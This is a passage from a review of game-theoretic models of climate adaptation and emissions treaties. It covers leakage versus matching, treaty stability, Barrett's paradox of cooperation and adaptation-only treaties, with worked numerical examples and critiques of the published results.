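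In an earlier version of Heuson, Peters and colleagues (2015), the two effects add up if the countries are similar enough. Early adaptation reduces the amount a country will want to cut, and technology for cutting emissions is worth less to a country that plans to cut little. So countries that adapt first invest less, cut less and adapt more than countries that set emissions first, and their total costs are higher. For very unequal countries, investment can rise or fall. Leaving investment aside, one of two such countries may cut more because the other has protected itself, but total cuts worldwide still fall. The abstract of the published version, which has the same title, says only that early adaptation "might reinforce" underinvestment.

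Heuson and colleagues therefore want countries to postpone decisions on adaptation, as far as possible, until they have settled their emissions. Climate negotiations in the 1990s in effect followed this order, because negotiators treated adaptation almost as a taboo. Heuson and colleagues admit that the order would be hard to restore, because the taboo was a habit of thought rather than a rule. As a second-best, they suggest linking adaptation to emissions cuts, for instance through the Green Climate Fund, which divides its money between the two, or through funds that pay for clean technology.

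The model supports postponing adaptation less strongly than it seems to. Because it is static, it leaves out the flood damage that countries could suffer while waiting for emissions talks to finish. Postponement would also remove only the strategic part of adaptation, which is 0.053 of the total 0.72 in the two-country offset example. The remaining 0.667 would still raise emissions well above the 0.5 emitted without adaptation. Tying the funds together seems more sensible because it does not require anyone to delay building a flood barrier.

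### When only some countries cooperate

Real treaties leave some countries out, and those countries respond to the members' adaptation. Breton and Sbragia model identical countries, some of which form a group that sets adaptation and emissions jointly, while the others each act in their own interest. They take the size of the group as given and do not examine whether members would want to leave.

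When countries choose adaptation before emissions, and cooperating countries and outsiders move at the same time, the cooperating countries adapt more and have lower welfare. Suppose two of four countries in the offset example cooperate. If both members add one unit of adaptation, the two outsiders together cut their emissions by 0.5. If a single outsider adds one unit, the other three countries cut theirs by only 0.31 in total. The larger response gives the pair more reason to adapt. Each member adapts by 1.08 and each outsider by 1.02. The members still emit less, 0.28 each against 0.61, and their welfare is −0.35 against the outsiders' 0.03.

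Breton and Sbragia report that, for some levels of climate damage, the cooperating countries cut emissions less than the outsiders do. In those cases, anyone judging countries by their emissions alone would mistake the free-riders for the cooperators.

If the cooperating countries instead move first in both adaptation and emissions, they always adapt less than the outsiders. A small group also cuts emissions less than the outsiders do and is better off than they are, much as Barrett's treaty members could shift part of their burden onto outsiders by moving first. In every arrangement that Breton and Sbragia examine, total welfare is lower when countries can use adaptation strategically than when they cannot.

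### Governments that dislike risk

All these results assume that leakage offsets only part of a cut, so early adaptation raises world emissions. In *Adaptation, mitigation and risk-taking in climate policy*, Auerswald, Konrad and Thum (2017) show that early adaptation can fail to raise world emissions if damage is uncertain and governments are risk-averse.

In this model, a government cares about its country's expected wealth and how widely that wealth might vary. Emissions cuts by any country scale down the whole range of possible damages. If country 2 cuts more, country 1 can reach the same level of safety with smaller cuts of its own, which saves it money. Country 1 may then accept more risk, because richer people usually worry less about a risk of a given size (economists call this decreasing absolute risk aversion). If this tendency is strong enough, country 1 drops more than a tonne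 of its own cuts for every tonne country 2 adds, and world emissions rise. With constant or increasing risk aversion, country 1 offsets only part of the extra cuts.

The same process works in reverse when a country commits early to a lot of adaptation. It will cut emissions less, which leaves the other country poorer and more exposed. The other country may then become so much more cautious that its extra cuts more than make up for the first country's smaller ones. Auerswald and colleagues conclude that early adaptation benefits the country that undertakes it and can lower the global risk from climate change, but leaves all other countries worse off.

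How much a country can shift this way also depends on its size. Auerswald and colleagues cite 2015 work by Farnham and Kennedy in which early adaptation reduces total cuts most when a large emitter uses it, because smaller emitters cannot make up the difference.

### When going first helps both countries

A country with a negative vulnerability parameter υ cuts more when others cut more, so a country facing such a partner has the opposite incentive to commit. It wants to convince the partner that cuts are coming. *Adaptation to climate change can support unilateral emission reductions* (Eisenack and Kähler, 2016) studies this case with two countries, one of which may move before the other.

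In the scaling example, where υ is −1/4, each country emits 0.8 and has a welfare of zero when both decide at once. If country 1 sets its emissions first, it chooses 0.766, and country 2, which then faces a milder climate and needs less protection, reduces its emissions to 0.795. Country 1's welfare rises to 0.001 and country 2's to 0.014. If country 1 instead commits to its adaptation first, it chooses 0.391 rather than 0.4, and its weaker defences make its later emissions cuts credible. Both countries gain again, but by less than when country 1 sets its emissions first.

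The gains are tiny in this example and most of them go to the follower, so a country's willingness to lead needs explaining. Eisenack and Kähler add a preliminary stage in which each country chooses whether to lead in emissions, in adaptation, in both or in neither. If only one country has a negative υ, it always becomes the follower, and the other leads in at least one of the two. If both have a negative υ, deciding everything at once is not an equilibrium. In both cases, every equilibrium has less adaptation and lower emissions than if neither country led, and both countries are better off. If υ is positive in both countries, neither becomes the leader, presumably because each wants to go first and they end up moving together.

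This argument for unilateral action depends both on the sign of υ and on the follower still being able to change its adaptation. If both countries in the scaling example have already built their defences, each tonne does country 2 the same harm whatever the total, so country 2 does not respond to country 1's emissions. More generally, once adaptation is fixed, the slope of the reaction function depends on D_EE, the rate at which marginal damage rises, instead of υ. The models take D_EE to be zero or positive, so irreversible defences in the following country rule out the matching cuts that leadership relies on.

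### Which defences can commit a country?

Much adaptation is useless as a commitment. Emergency shelters, sandbags and back-up generators are what Breton and Sbragia call reactive adaptation, which governments provide when a flood arrives or shortly before. Early-warning systems are proactive, but they are cheap compared with a dam, and a government can let them decay. Breton and Sbragia add that the two kinds are hard to separate when the climate keeps changing, since a response to one flood is also preparation for the next.

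Large public works come closer to what the models assume. *The Impact of Adaptation on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* lists dams, dykes, storm-surge barriers, ports and the layout of cities, and gives three cases in which a country adapted before deciding how much to cut its emissions. The Netherlands built the Delta Works between 1954 and 1997 in response to the 1953 North Sea flood. Egypt built the Aswan High Dam between 1960 and 1970 to protect against floods and droughts. Bangladesh has planted forests along its coast since 1966 to weaken cyclones and storm surges.

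All three projects began long before the UN climate convention of 1992, so their builders cannot have meant to shift emissions cuts onto other countries. Part of the mechanism works without that intention, because protecting a coast reduces the harm from each additional tonne of emissions. But the projects are not evidence of the over-building in the models, where a government spends more on a barrier than the barrier is worth as protection because it expects foreign governments to notice and emit less.

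They also differ in how firmly they commit a country. People can cut down a coastal forest, but nobody is likely to dismantle the Delta Works. Foreign governments can see either by satellite, but to respond as the models assume, they would also have to estimate how much it lowers the country's marginal damage from emissions, which is harder to observe. The Delta Works protect against the sea but not against heat, drought or the loss of trade with countries that have suffered worse, so they may lower the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide by much less than their size suggests. Engineers also design a barrier for a certain height of water. As the sea approaches that height, each further centimetre becomes more dangerous, and the country may have more reason to cut emissions than it had when the barrier was new.

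The two-stage models give each country a single chance to commit to adaptation, which suits a storm barrier better than the many smaller measures that a country can keep adjusting. A barrier lasts for decades, while governments revise their climate targets every few years, so a barrier built today comes before most of the emissions decisions that matter. But any country can also build more defences later if its partners cut emissions less than it expected.

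## Treaty models that coordinate emissions only

An emissions-only treaty sets its members' emissions and leaves adaptation to each government. In the basic game, only two or three countries join such a treaty, however many there are in the world. Several economists have found that more countries, in some cases all of them, may join once they can adapt. Others have found that these larger treaties usually achieve very little.

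In most of these models, countries adapt at the same time as they set their emissions, or afterwards. In that case, members and outsiders adapt by the same amount, as Bayramoglu and colleagues show, and outsiders are better off because they cut less. But a member thinking of leaving must compare its present welfare with what it would get outside the smaller treaty. Adaptation can affect this comparison by reducing the cuts that the treaty requires, so a country saves less by leaving. It can also change how strongly the remaining members react to a departure.

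### A weaker temptation to leave

In *Adaptation effectiveness and free-riding incentives in international environmental agreements*, Benchekroun, Marrouch and Ray Chaudhuri (2011) showed that more effective adaptation weakens a country's incentive to free-ride on a global emissions treaty. They added that it can raise the gains from global cooperation.

Both effects appear in the offset example, where a unit of adaptation protects one country as well as a one-unit cut in world emissions would. Suppose there are ten countries and γ = δ = 1/2. Without adaptation, a country that leaves a treaty of all ten raises its welfare by 0.94. Adaptation reduces this gain to 0.89 and increases the gain from full cooperation. The incentive to leave is still too strong, however, and no treaty of any size is stable in this example, with or without adaptation.

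The reason is leakage. With ten countries and the benefit function e(2 − e), even a treaty of two is stable only if the vulnerability parameter υ is below about 0.087. In the offset example, adaptation lowers υ only from 1 to 0.5. If υ starts close to the threshold, adaptation can make a treaty of two stable. Furini and Bosello (2020), in *Accounting for adaptation and its effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, found parameter values at which two countries form a treaty if they can adapt but not if they cannot. Nobody has found a treaty of more than two countries in models of this kind when υ is positive and all countries set their emissions simultaneously.

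In one set of simulations by Bayramoglu and colleagues, adaptation appears to make small treaties somewhat more common, which agrees with Furini and Bosello's result. The simulations cover 1,701 combinations of parameters with positive υ. The paper reports a treaty of two in every run without adaptation but in only 105 runs with it, which would mean that adaptation can shrink a treaty. The first figure looks like a mistake, because the stability formula in the paper's appendix implies that, without adaptation, a treaty of two is stable in only 63 of the runs.

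### How matching holds a treaty together

The optimistic case depends on a negative υ, which makes a country cut more when others cut more. Under leakage, the first few countries to sign can end up worse off than with no treaty at all. Bayramoglu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if υ is zero or negative. In that case, each time a country joins, the enlarged group as a whole is better off than its members were before. If υ is negative, outsiders also cut more as the treaty grows.

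That makes joining attractive, but it does not by itself stop a country from staying out and enjoying everyone else's cuts. Large treaties survive because of what the other members do when one of them leaves. Take ten countries with the scaling damage function, in which adaptation lowers the harm from every tonne:

W_i = e_i(2 − e_i) − (0.2 − a_i)E − δa_i².

When δ is 26, every country stops emitting under a treaty of all ten. No country then needs protection, so the first tonne anyone emitted would do the full harm of 0.2 to each country. Each country's welfare is zero.

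If one country leaves and starts to emit, the climate worsens and all ten countries build defences, so an extra tonne harms each of them less. The nine remaining members then have less reason to cut emissions, so they emit more, which leads to further adaptation. This feedback stops when the leaver emits 0.98 and each of the nine members emits 0.84. Adaptation then removes four-fifths of the harm from each tonne. Leaving would give the country a welfare of −0.006, slightly less than it has as a member, so it stays.

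If no country could adapt, the nine remaining members would still cut their emissions by 90 percent after the departure, and the country that left would get 0.63. The threat against leaving is therefore credible but mild without adaptation, and adaptation makes it severe.

The example also shows how special the conditions are:

| Ten countries, scaling damage | Harm per tonne that adaptation removes with no treaty | Gain per country from full cooperation | Welfare of a country that leaves a treaty of all (0 if it stays) | Stable treaties |
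|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 0.81 | 0.63 | 3 |
| δ = 30 | 82% | 0.16 | 0.13 | 3 |
| δ = 26 | 96% | 0.04 | −0.01 | 3 and 10 |

If adaptation becomes 15 percent more expensive, the treaty shrinks back to three members. When a treaty of all ten countries is stable, a treaty of three is also stable, and a fourth country would lose by joining the three on its own, so the other seven would have to sign together. The treaty of all ten becomes stable only when it can gain very little, because countries that protect themselves this well have already avoided most of the loss that a treaty could prevent.

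Bayramoglu and colleagues obtain results of the same kind for two damage functions. In the first, damage rises linearly with emissions, and the stable treaty has three members without adaptation and at least three with it. The second is their more flexible function, in which damage can accelerate. There the stable treaty has at most two members without adaptation, and at least three with it if υ is zero or negative. Their 2016 version reports how often the larger treaties appear among ten countries:

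| Damage function, υ negative | Valid runs | Members without adaptation | Members with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in emissions | 2,620 | 3 | 3 in 2,616 runs, 10 in 4 |
| Flexible, first range of parameters | 18,676 | 2 | 3 in every run |
| Flexible, second range of parameters | 3,967 | 2 | 3 in 3,961 runs, 10 in 6 |

All ten countries join the treaty in 10 of more than 25,000 runs. This share depends on which parameters the economists chose to try, so it means little in itself, but it suggests that treaties with full participation are hard to find.

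Bayramoglu and colleagues conclude that the fear of adaptation weakening emissions cuts may be unwarranted, but their tables give this only limited support. Average global cuts were smaller with adaptation than without it in all three sets of runs, falling from 1.25 to 0.38 in the first set. Cuts were larger with adaptation only when all ten countries joined the treaty. In the four runs of the first set where that happened, the treaty raised global welfare by 1.4 percent. The three-member treaty without adaptation raised it by 50 percent, but from a much lower starting point.

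### When countries can only say yes or no

Barrett takes a different route in *Dikes vs. Windmills*, which dates from 2008 and appeared in its final form in 2020. Each country either cuts its emissions or does not, and either adapts or does not. Treaty members decide on emissions first, outsiders decide next, and all countries then choose whether to adapt. According to Breton and Sbragia, who summarise the model, a country's welfare is

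W_i = λe_i − γE(1 − βa_i) − δa_i,

where e_i is 1 if the country pollutes and 0 if it does not, a_i is 1 if it adapts, and β is the share of damage that adaptation removes. Barrett assumes that countries acting alone would all adapt and none would cut, while countries acting jointly would all cut and none would adapt.

In this model, the availability of adaptation never reduces the number of countries in an emissions treaty and can increase it, even if no country ends up adapting. In an example with ten countries, each treaty member gives up λ = 2.5 by cutting emissions and gains γ = 1 for every member that cuts. Without adaptation, a group therefore benefits from cutting only if it has at least three members. A treaty of three is stable because if one member left, the other two would go back to polluting.

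In the version with adaptation, a country can remove 80 percent of its damage at a cost of δ = 4. If every country pollutes and adapts, each gets −3.5, compared with −7.5 without adaptation. Six countries would no longer gain by cutting emissions together, because the four remaining polluters would leave each of the six with −4. Seven would gain, because three polluters would leave each of them with −3. A treaty of seven is therefore stable, since if one member left, the other six would stop cutting and its payoff would fall from −3 to −3.5. World emissions are 3, compared with 7 under the smaller treaty, and with so little pollution no country adapts.

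Here, the option to adapt makes the lack of a treaty less harmful, so more countries must take part to make cutting emissions worthwhile, and each of them becomes indispensable. The treaty captures 36 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 30 percent for the three-member treaty without adaptation, although the possible gain is half as large with adaptation.

It is unclear how much this result applies to real treaties. Members would all stop cutting emissions if one left largely because the model only lets countries choose whether to cut, while real governments can cut by a little or a lot. Breton and Sbragia make the same criticism and add that it is hard to tell how much the result depends on letting members move first or on the form of the damage function.

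### What the larger treaties achieve

The paradox of cooperation, Barrett's finding that treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation would gain little, came from a model without adaptation. To find out whether it survives, Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021), in *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, measure treaties with two indices. The Importance of Cooperation Index (ICI) is the percentage by which full cooperation would raise global welfare above its level without any treaty:

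ICI = 100 × (W_full − W_none)/W_none.

The Improvement upon No Cooperation Index (INI) does the same for the treaty that actually forms:

INI = 100 × (W_treaty − W_none)/W_none.

A treaty can disappoint either because the ICI is low, so even full participation would bring little, or because the ICI is high but the INI is low, so cooperation matters but few countries take part. Both would have to be high to escape the paradox.

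Finus and colleagues use the flexible damage function to simulate 100 identical countries. They also let treaty members set their emissions before outsiders do, as Marrouch and Ray Chaudhuri did in a 2011 paper. Under leakage, moving first makes membership more attractive, as in Barrett's original model. When members move first under matching, all countries benefit, but outsiders benefit most, so staying out becomes more tempting. In two of the runs under matching, all 100 countries sign if everyone moves at once, but only three sign if members move first.

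The simulations with a positive υ closely reproduce Barrett's pattern. When cutting emissions is expensive, full cooperation would raise welfare by 136 percent. If all countries move at once, two sign and the treaty raises welfare by 0.8 percent. If members move first, three sign and it raises welfare by 1.9 percent. As cutting emissions becomes cheaper, treaties whose members move first grow to 5, 15 and finally 100 members, while the gain from full cooperation falls to 3.2 percent, 0.3 percent and finally almost zero.

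With a negative υ, the treaty has three members whenever cooperation matters. In the base case, full cooperation would raise welfare by 176 percent, but the treaty raises it by only 0.2 percent. Because the model has 100 identical countries, the three members produce only 3 percent of the world's emissions without a treaty, so a treaty of three large emitters would do better. In cases where all 100 countries sign, the gain is at most 0.01 percent. Finus and colleagues judge that adaptation does not solve the paradox of cooperation.

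They report one exception, in which both indices are high. It occurs if countries match each other's cuts, all of them join, and adaptation and mitigation are complements, so that a better-protected country has more reason to cut its emissions. In terms of the damage function, υ is negative and the cross term D_Ea is positive. (Breton and Sbragia's survey reverses both signs.) Finus and colleagues consider complements unlikely. After an extensive search, they found only one study that claims such a relationship, Yohe and Strzepek's 2007 study of flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and the Ganges.

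The exception is even weaker than this suggests. The gains in these runs exceed a million percent because the parameters lie within 0.05 percent of the point where the model stops having a sensible solution. In one run, the paper's formulas imply total cuts of about 0.04 units under a treaty of three countries and more than 9,000 under a treaty of all countries. The simulations do not cap cuts, although a country can hardly cut more than it emits, so Rubio and Ulph's objection to Barrett's simulations applies here too.

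There is very little direct evidence on matching. Finus and colleagues looked for estimates of how countries' emissions cuts respond to one another and found none they could use. Some statistical studies find that neighbouring countries or regions tighten their environmental standards together, but these studies attribute this to political pressure, trade and the spread of technology, and do not include adaptation.

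### How good adaptation has to be

The table for ten countries suggested that a treaty of all needs adaptation to remove nearly all the harm from emissions. We can work out how nearly. For N identical countries with the benefit function e(2 − e) and damage that gives a constant υ, a treaty of all is stable only if

−υ ≥ 2(N − 3)/((N − 2)(N² − N + 2)).

But −υ must also stay below the limit of 2/N². With ten countries, υ must lie between −0.02 and −0.0190. With 100 countries, the width of the allowed range is only 0.04 percent of the limit.

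In the scaling example, υ also determines how much harm adaptation removes. If nobody cuts emissions, adaptation lowers the harm from each tonne by a share of −υN/(γρ), where γρ is the harm without adaptation. Full cooperation would push emissions below zero if γρ were greater than 2/N. Together, this limit and the stability condition imply that all countries will sign only if adaptation can remove at least 95.1 percent of the harm when there are ten countries, or 99.96 percent when there are 100.

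Borrero and Rubio (2021), in *An Adaptation-Mitigation Game*, reached the same conclusion with a model in which countries adapt before they set their emissions. They use the scaling damage function, with an upper limit on the share of damage that adaptation can remove. Breton and Sbragia report that, with 100 countries, an emissions-only treaty that includes every country is stable only if this limit exceeds 99.95 percent. Otherwise the treaty has three members.

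The order of decisions makes no difference here because, with this damage function, outsiders that have already built their defences do not adjust their emissions in response to other countries' emissions, and no country can make them cut more by building a sea wall. Borrero and Rubio obtain the same numbers for a treaty that covers both emissions and adaptation.

A limit of 99.95 percent is effectively no limit. Sea walls do not protect coral reefs, and air conditioning does not help people who work outdoors. Borrero and Rubio conclude that adaptation does not increase participation for reasonable values, and their result applies to the damage function most favourable to matching.

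Rubio's earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements: Adaptation and Complementarity* (2018), reaches a more hopeful result. It compares two models in which damage rises linearly with emissions and countries adapt after setting their emissions. In both models, countries match each other's cuts. If adaptation reduces the harm from each tonne by a fixed amount, as in the scaling example, the only stable treaty has three members, however large the gains from full cooperation. If adaptation reduces the harm by a proportion, treaties become larger as those gains rise.

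The second result contradicts the paradox of cooperation without needing adaptation and mitigation to be complements. It is the best theoretical evidence that an emissions-only treaty could be both large and worthwhile. But Rubio concludes that matching can favour cooperation but is not sufficient for it, and that much depends on exactly how adaptation reduces damage. A government does not know whether its country's sea walls and irrigation canals reduce harm by subtraction or by proportion, and few people would expect a climate treaty's success to depend on the difference.

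### When emissions cuts make adaptation work better

All the models so far treat adaptation as equally effective in a mild climate and a severe one. Furini and Bosello think this is unrealistic. A flood barrier can fail if the water rises too high, and may then make matters worse by keeping the water in. Health services and firefighters cope better with a few heatstroke patients or forest fires than with many. If they are right, emissions cuts would have two opposite effects on adaptation, making it less necessary but more effective.

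If f is the strength of the first effect and h is the strength of the second, adaptation and mitigation are substitutes when f is larger and complements when h is larger. Countries match each other's cuts if (h − f)² is large enough compared with the rate at which damage accelerates and the cost of adaptation.

Furini and Bosello argue that the new effect makes countries less likely to match each other's cuts. They reason that a country that cuts emissions now helps others twice, by reducing their damage and by making their defences work better, so there is more to gain from free-riding. The new effect does make matching less likely when h is less than twice f, because the two effects then partly cancel. When h is more than twice f, it makes matching more likely. In all their simulations that combine matching with complements, f is 1 and h is above 4. Without the new effect, the countries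 in those simulations would have responded to others' cuts by emitting more.

In the simulations with 100 countries, treaties have at most two members under leakage and either three or 100 under matching. If adaptation and mitigation are substitutes, a treaty of all 100 countries barely raises welfare. If they are complements, a treaty of three countries raises welfare by 1 to 2 percent, and a treaty of all 100 raises it by hundreds of thousands of percent or more.

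These last figures have the same defect as the exception in Finus and colleagues' paper. When h rises from 4.3 to 4.6055 with everything else unchanged, the stable treaty jumps from three members to 100 and the world's total cuts from 0.69 to 560,000, which is more than any country has to cut. The argument that a milder climate makes defences work better is convincing, and it gives governments one more reason to cut emissions. But the simulations do not show that this effect would produce a large treaty.

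The results differ mainly because of what each model assumes about damage and timing:

| Assumption | Members of a stable emissions-only treaty | Gain from the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage, all countries move at once (Finus and colleagues) | At most 2 of 100 | Under 1% of welfare, where full cooperation would gain up to 136% |
| Leakage, treaty members move first (Finus and colleagues) | 3 to 100 of 100 | 1.9% with 3 members, practically nothing with 100 |
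| Matching, adaptation and mitigation substitutes (Finus and colleagues) | 3 or 100 of 100 | About 0.2% with 3 members, at most 0.01% with 100 |
| Matching, adaptation and mitigation complements (Finus and colleagues) | 3 or 100 of 100 | Under 1% with 3 members, over a million percent with 100, but only with impossibly large cuts |
| Adaptation first, with a limit on how much damage it can remove (Borrero and Rubio) | 3, or all 100 if it can remove over 99.95% | Not measured |
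| Adaptation reduces harm by a proportion (Rubio) | More members when full cooperation would gain more | Potentially large |
| Cuts make adaptation more effective, matching (Furini and Bosello) | 3 or 100 of 100 | Practically nothing with 100 members if substitutes; if complements, 1–2% with 3 members and an implausibly large gain with 100 |
| Yes-or-no choices (Barrett) | Never fewer than without adaptation, sometimes more | 36% of the possible gain in the ten-country example |

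## Treaty models that also coordinate adaptation

Including adaptation in a climate treaty helps mainly if countries adapt before they set their emissions, because otherwise their adaptation needs no coordination. When they adapt first, each invests too much in adaptation in order to shift emissions cuts onto the others, and all of them could gain by agreeing to invest less.

*The Impact of Adaptation on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* examines what treaties that coordinate adaptation could achieve. In its model, countries first decide whether to join a treaty, then adapt, and finally set their emissions. Besides emissions-only treaties, the paper covers adaptation-only treaties, whose members coordinate adaptation but set emissions individually, and full treaties, whose members coordinate both. The model uses the same damage function as the offset example.

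### Agreeing to build less

In the offset example with two countries and γ = δ = 1/2, an adaptation-only treaty lowers each country's adaptation from 0.72 to 0.55 and its emissions from 0.68 to 0.64. Each country's welfare rises from 0.434 to 0.455, which is also higher than the 0.444 it gets when both countries choose adaptation and emissions at the same time. The members deliberately adapt less than they need to, because a poorly protected country has more reason to cut its emissions later.

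Two countries would do better still with an emissions-only treaty, which gives each of them 0.5. The advantage of coordinating adaptation is that more countries will join. With ten countries and otherwise the same numbers, no emissions-only treaty was stable when countries chose everything at once, but an adaptation-only treaty of five is:

| Members | Adaptation, each member | Adaptation, each outsider | World emissions | Welfare, each member | Welfare, each outsider |
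|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.86 | 3.22 | – | −2.12 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 3.06 | −1.93 | −1.82 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 1.71 | 2.95 | −1.81 | −1.62 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 2.81 | −1.66 | −1.38 |
| 10 | 0.40 | – | 2.00 | −1.00 | – |

A member that left the treaty of five would get −1.82 instead of −1.81, and an outsider that joined would get −1.66 instead of −1.62.

The treaty grows to five members because when one country adapts more, others do too. If a member leaves and adapts more, world emissions rise, so the remaining members and the outsiders also adapt more, which makes leaving less attractive. Under an emissions treaty with leakage, outsiders instead respond to a departure by cutting emissions more, which reduces the loss for the country that left.

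### Treaties among 100 countries

*The Impact of Adaptation on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* reports that, with 100 countries, an emissions-only treaty never has more than two members, while the other two kinds can include every country. Participation is high when climate damage is severe relative to the cost of cutting emissions, which γ measures. In the results below, γ is about 312 times δ, and the savings are relative to having no treaty.

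| γ | Members, adaptation-only treaty | Members, full treaty | Total costs saved, adaptation-only | Total costs saved, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 2 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.39 | 76 | 66 | 27% | 39% |
| 1.6 | 93 | 91 | 85% | 88% |
| 6.25 | 98 | 98 | 98% | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

This reverses the paradox of cooperation, since the largest treaties form where cooperation would bring the largest gains. The reversal also occurs when υ is positive, so it does not require countries to match each other's emissions cuts.

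When γ is 0.39, each country cuts its emissions by 8 percent without a treaty and would cut them by 93 percent under full cooperation. The 76 members of the adaptation-only treaty cut theirs by 27 percent, although they made no commitment to cut emissions. The 66 members of the full treaty cut theirs by 41 percent. World emissions fall by 15 percent under the adaptation-only treaty and 23 percent under the full treaty.

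A full treaty is stable because its members shift from cutting emissions to building adaptation when others stay out. If one of the 66 countries leaves, its own emissions rise by about 0.35 units. The other 65 then find adaptation more worthwhile, and their emissions rise by about 0.72 units in total. The departing country therefore faces a much worse climate than its own extra emissions would cause.

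The parameters are extreme, however. In every combination the paper tabulates, a country acting alone builds enough adaptation to offset more than 99 percent of global emissions. When γ is 0.39, this adaptation costs the country about ten times as much as eliminating its own emissions would. The enormous savings in the table come largely from ending a race to build adaptation, and no real country is in such a race. The ten-country example shows that an adaptation-only treaty can form with less extreme adaptation, but that treaty closes only about a fifth of the welfare gap between no cooperation and full cooperation.

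The choice of damage function also matters. With the scaling function, Borrero and Rubio find that an adaptation-only treaty has just six members unless adaptation can remove almost all damage.

The proof that emissions-only treaties can have at most two members holds every country's adaptation fixed when a member leaves, as if it left after the defences were built. But in the three-stage game, countries decide on membership first, so one that stays out can build different defences. Solving that game for γ = 0.39 gives a stable emissions-only treaty of four countries. This treaty lowers world emissions by less than half a percent, so the practical conclusion still holds.

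### Who adapts more

Under an adaptation-only treaty, members adapt less than outsiders, as the ten-country table shows. In a full treaty they adapt more, because each member takes into account that its barrier makes outsiders cut more, to the benefit of all members. (If only one country stays out, everyone adapts equally.)

*The Impact of Adaptation on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* reports that members of emissions-only treaties always adapt more. This appears to be a mistake, because the calculation assumes that a member's emissions cut depends on that member's own adaptation, whereas in the paper's solution every member's cut depends on the members' average adaptation. Correcting this changes the result for large treaties.

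Suppose that n of N countries are members. If an outsider builds a barrier, the other N − n − 1 outsiders cut emissions a little more. The n members also cut more, and each reacts n times as strongly as an outsider because it counts the harm to all members. The total reaction is proportional to N − n − 1 + n². If a member builds a barrier, all n members cut less, so each of the N − n outsiders reacts n times as strongly as it would to an outsider's barrier. The total reaction is then proportional to n(N − n). Outsiders therefore gain more from overbuilding than members do, and adapt more, once n exceeds (N − 1)/2. With 100 countries, this happens when at least half have joined.

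Rohrer and Rubio (2023), in *The Strategic Role of Adaptation in International Environmental Agreements*, use a different damage function. In their survey, Breton and Sbragia report both that members of a full treaty in this model adapt less than outsiders and that they always adapt more, and they also contradict themselves on large emissions-only treaties. Solving the model as stated in their survey gives the same pattern as in the offset example. Members adapt more than outsiders in a full treaty and less in an adaptation-only one. In an emissions-only treaty, they adapt more only if they are a minority, with the same threshold of (N − 1)/2.

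### A treaty that every country would sign?

Rohrer and Rubio reach the most optimistic result in this literature. When adaptation comes first and the treaty covers both adaptation and emissions, a treaty of all countries is stable, even when it brings large gains. Treaties that cover only one of the two remain small. According to Breton and Sbragia, the limits are two members for emissions-only treaties and three for adaptation-only treaties, and the treaty of all countries is the only stable full treaty whatever the parameters. They give welfare in the model as

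W_i = e_i(2 − e_i) − γ(1 − βa_i/(a_i + 1))E² − δa_i,

where β is the largest share of damage that adaptation can remove. Adaptation reduces damage by a proportion here, and each further unit removes less than the one before.

But the result does not hold for all parameter values in this version of the model. With ten countries, γ = δ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, each country in a full treaty cuts its emissions by 38 percent and has a welfare of 0.59. If one country stays out, the other nine still cut theirs by 36 percent and the outsider's welfare rises to 0.69, so a member of the full treaty would leave.

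This is because the nine members have almost no strategic reason to build more when there is only one outsider, so they hardly punish the departure. Either the published model contains something that the survey leaves out, or the result needs narrower conditions than the survey reports. Until someone settles this, relying on the claim that a full treaty attracts everyone would be unwise.

### Defection after the defences are built

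Even a full treaty that many countries join may not last. Once its members have built their defences, they have only the emissions cuts left to make, so they face the same choice about whether to stay as members of an emissions-only treaty. The limit of two members applies exactly at this stage, because no country can still change its adaptation. *The Impact of Adaptation on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* concludes that a full treaty of three or more countries would not survive renegotiation at this point.

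The paper also calculates what happens if the 66 members build as the treaty requires and then abandon their joint cuts. World emissions rise only from 70.7 to 71.4, because the former members still cut their emissions by 27 percent instead of 41, and the outsiders cut theirs by 32 percent instead of 6. The defences in this example are just high enough for the emissions that countries expected. If emissions exceed that level, every country is exposed, especially the outsiders, who built lower defences. This result depends on no country being able to raise its defences afterwards. With adaptation this cheap, the outsiders would surely rather do that than cut a third of their emissions.

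Countries that foresee the collapse would not plan their adaptation around joint emissions cuts. The paper therefore suggests treating the adaptation-only treaty as the realistic version of a full treaty, since its members expect from the start that each will set its own emissions.

The adaptation-only treaty has its own weakness, though, because its members promise to build fewer defences than they would like, and irreversibility does not stop them from adding more later. In the example with 76 members, a member that raised its defences slightly after emissions were set would avoid about 2.8 euros of damage for each euro it spent. Every member would have this incentive, but the model rules out later additions.

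### Pledges instead of joint decisions

In all these treaties, the members act as a single bloc in whatever the treaty covers. Under the Paris Agreement, by contrast, each country decides how much to cut. Breton and Sbragia (2024), in *International environmental agreements in the presence of adaptation and self-image*, model a treaty of this kind. Its members pledge to meet a common emissions target T, the same for each country, and then choose their adaptation and their emissions separately. What distinguishes them from outsiders is that they care about their image. A member's utility is

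W_i + s(E/N)(T − e_i),

where W_i is its ordinary welfare. A country that emits less than the target feels pride, and one that emits more feels shame, for instance because other governments and campaigners criticise it at the regular reviews. The feeling is stronger when average world emissions, E/N, are higher. The weight s depends on how concerned countries are about the climate and how ambitious the pledge is.

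The option to adapt never increases treaty participation in this model, and usually reduces it because adaptation benefits outsiders slightly more than members. Emissions rise, but welfare rises too.

Breton and Sbragia also compare treaties that 55 percent of 100 countries join, a figure meant to recall the minimum participation clause of the Paris Agreement. The target has to be slightly weaker with adaptation to keep that many countries in:

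| 55 percent participation | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.848 | 0.851 |
| Emissions, each member | 0.701 | 0.705 |
| Emissions, each outsider | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| Welfare, each member | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Welfare, each outsider | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Adaptation raises emissions by only about half a percent, but the outsiders were cutting less than 1 percent to begin with, and adaptation halves that cut. The members cut about 30 percent because of their image. The model assumes that adaptation does not directly affect this motive, since pride and shame depend on world emissions rather than on the country's own exposure. In the model, people behind a good sea wall feel as guilty about missing their target as people who are flooded every winter. If people who feel safe care less about the pledge, adaptation would raise emissions by more than the table shows.

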